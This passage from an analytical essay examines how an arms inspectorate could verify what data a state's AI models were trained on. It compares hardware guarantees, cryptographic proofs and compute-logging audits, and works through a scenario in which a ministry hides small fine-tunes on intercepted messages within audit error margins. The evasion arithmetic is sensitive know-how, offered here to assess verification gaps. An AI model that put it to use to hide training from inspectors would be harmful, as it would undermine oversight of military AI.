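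*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers tamper-proof add-ons that could report whether a model was trained on particular types of data. A state keeps its chips in its own buildings, so it can take its time attacking the hardware. Ansari thinks this is tolerable because even a major power couldn't alter thousands of chips one by one, and inspectors would have a chance of finding the damage. But a small training run doesn't need thousands of chips. Eight altered chips would be enough to train most of the targeting and intelligence models described earlier.

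The third option, **cryptographic proof**, requires no trust in anyone's hardware. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a computation gave a stated result, and anyone can check it without seeing the inputs. In 2023, Choi et al. and Shavit both rejected cryptographic proofs of training as far too slow.

Proving that a particular model was run has become more practical. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve lets a client verify which model answered a prompt, at 70 to 95 times the normal cost. If proving training multiplied the computation by the same factor, a proof for a run of 10^24 operations would take nearly 10^26 operations.

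Labelling data also means running a model, and a proof looks more feasible here. A classifier with 100 million parameters needs about 2 × 10^19 operations to label 100 billion tokens. With FlashProve's 95-fold overhead, a proof would take 1.9 × 10^21 operations, or 55 days on one H100. FlashProve was built for a different type of model, so the overhead might differ, and the proof would also have to keep the data secret. The agency would still need another way to show that it had trained on the labelled data and nothing else.

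### How ready the tools are

Ansari rates 20 hardware methods for enforcing rules on AI. The ones that bear on a training-data declaration are mostly unfinished:

| Method | Ansari's rating, April 2026 | Main weakness for checking data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On-site inspection | Deployable now | Takes many staff and isn't continuous |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection | Can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing by itself |
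| Chip registry | Near-term | Doesn't record what the chips do |
| Counters of operations on the chip | Needs research and development | Measure compute, not content |
| Trusted execution environments for training | Needs research and development | Limited to small workloads |
| Proof of training | Needs research and development | No provably secure and efficient version |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the on-chip methods, and another four years to put enough of the new chips into use. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful that states could eventually combine several independent methods, but they expect states to evade the technical ones until research advances. Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those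 people are. These assessments all concern projects that use thousands of chips for months.

David (in Somerville), who writes as a non-expert, suggests in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (December 2026) that states agreeing to pause training now would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let them turn the data centres back on. A domain-specific threshold applies while data centres keep running, so it needs those tools from the start.

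### Logging every workload

A more immediate option is to improve ordinary record-keeping. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost any limit on AI research fails if a company can do the forbidden work on unmonitored computers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to account for all of a company's chips.

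The company would log every job with its chip-hours, type of chip, time and user. For research jobs, it would also record the code, the datasets and any other jobs they started. People and AI models would then sort the jobs by purpose, and the company would estimate how much computing power stood idle. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of a random sample of projects. An outside auditor would check them.

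Dean and Larsen want to slow progress at the leading AI companies, so their categories separate research that makes AI more capable from everything else. An arms inspectorate could instead use the categories "trained on domain data" and "not trained on domain data". The dataset entries in the log would be especially useful, because inspectors could pick a job and ask to see its data in a trusted cluster.

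They acknowledge that the basic version would not hold up against a company determined to cheat, but argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even under significant pressure. This figure is an estimate for a proposed system rather than a measured audit result, and in their blog version Larsen and Dean add that they aren't very confident in any particular detail. A 6% error may still be good enough for their purpose. Their example is slowing a company by cutting its capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%, and an error of a few percentage points is tolerable for a cut that large.

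### A hidden fine-tune

A training run too small to matter under a compute threshold can still cross a data threshold. Suppose a ministry has a site with 1,000 H100s and accurately declares a 29-day run of 10^24 operations on civilian text. During the same month, it also uses 10^21 operations to fine-tune a model on intercepted messages, and doesn't declare this second run. That is enough compute to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 2.4 billion tokens.

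The fine-tune is a thousandth the size of the declared run. One eight-chip server could do it in three and a half days, and the whole site in 42 minutes. A large training run can easily lose that much time to a hardware fault.

| Error in the compute accounts | Compute it could hide | Fine-tunes of 10^21 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 10^21 | 1 |
| 1% | 10^22 | 10 |
| 3% | 3 × 10^22 | 30 |
| 6% | 6 × 10^22 | 60 |
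| 30% | 3 × 10^23 | 300 |

With Dean and Larsen's margin of 6%, the ministry could hide 60 fine-tunes of this size. To detect even one from the totals, inspectors would have to account for all the site's computing to within 0.1%. The last row shows the margin that the European Commission allows companies in their own estimates.

The other checks do little better. A proof of training data for the declared run would succeed, because the ministry described that run truthfully. Even if the log included the fine-tune under a false name, inspectors who examined 30 jobs chosen in proportion to their compute would have a 3% chance of picking it. Kimpson's monitor might detect the fine-tune on chips that were supposed to be idle, but the ministry could run the fine-tune on chips declared to be training. Tests of the finished model would help only if the ministry handed over the fine-tuned copy.

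Shavit's snapshots have the best chance of catching the fine-tune, because any snapshot from it would lack a declared transcript. If each chip saved a snapshot every ten days, the eight chips would save about three in total. But inspectors who sampled the site at the rate suited to a limit of 10^24, about six chips a month, would have only a 1.5% chance of finding one. For a 90% chance, they would have to examine about 820 of the 1,000 chips. Daily snapshots would reduce that to about 260 but would interrupt the declared run ten times as often. The ministry could avoid these inspections by moving the work to a server that isn't in the registry.
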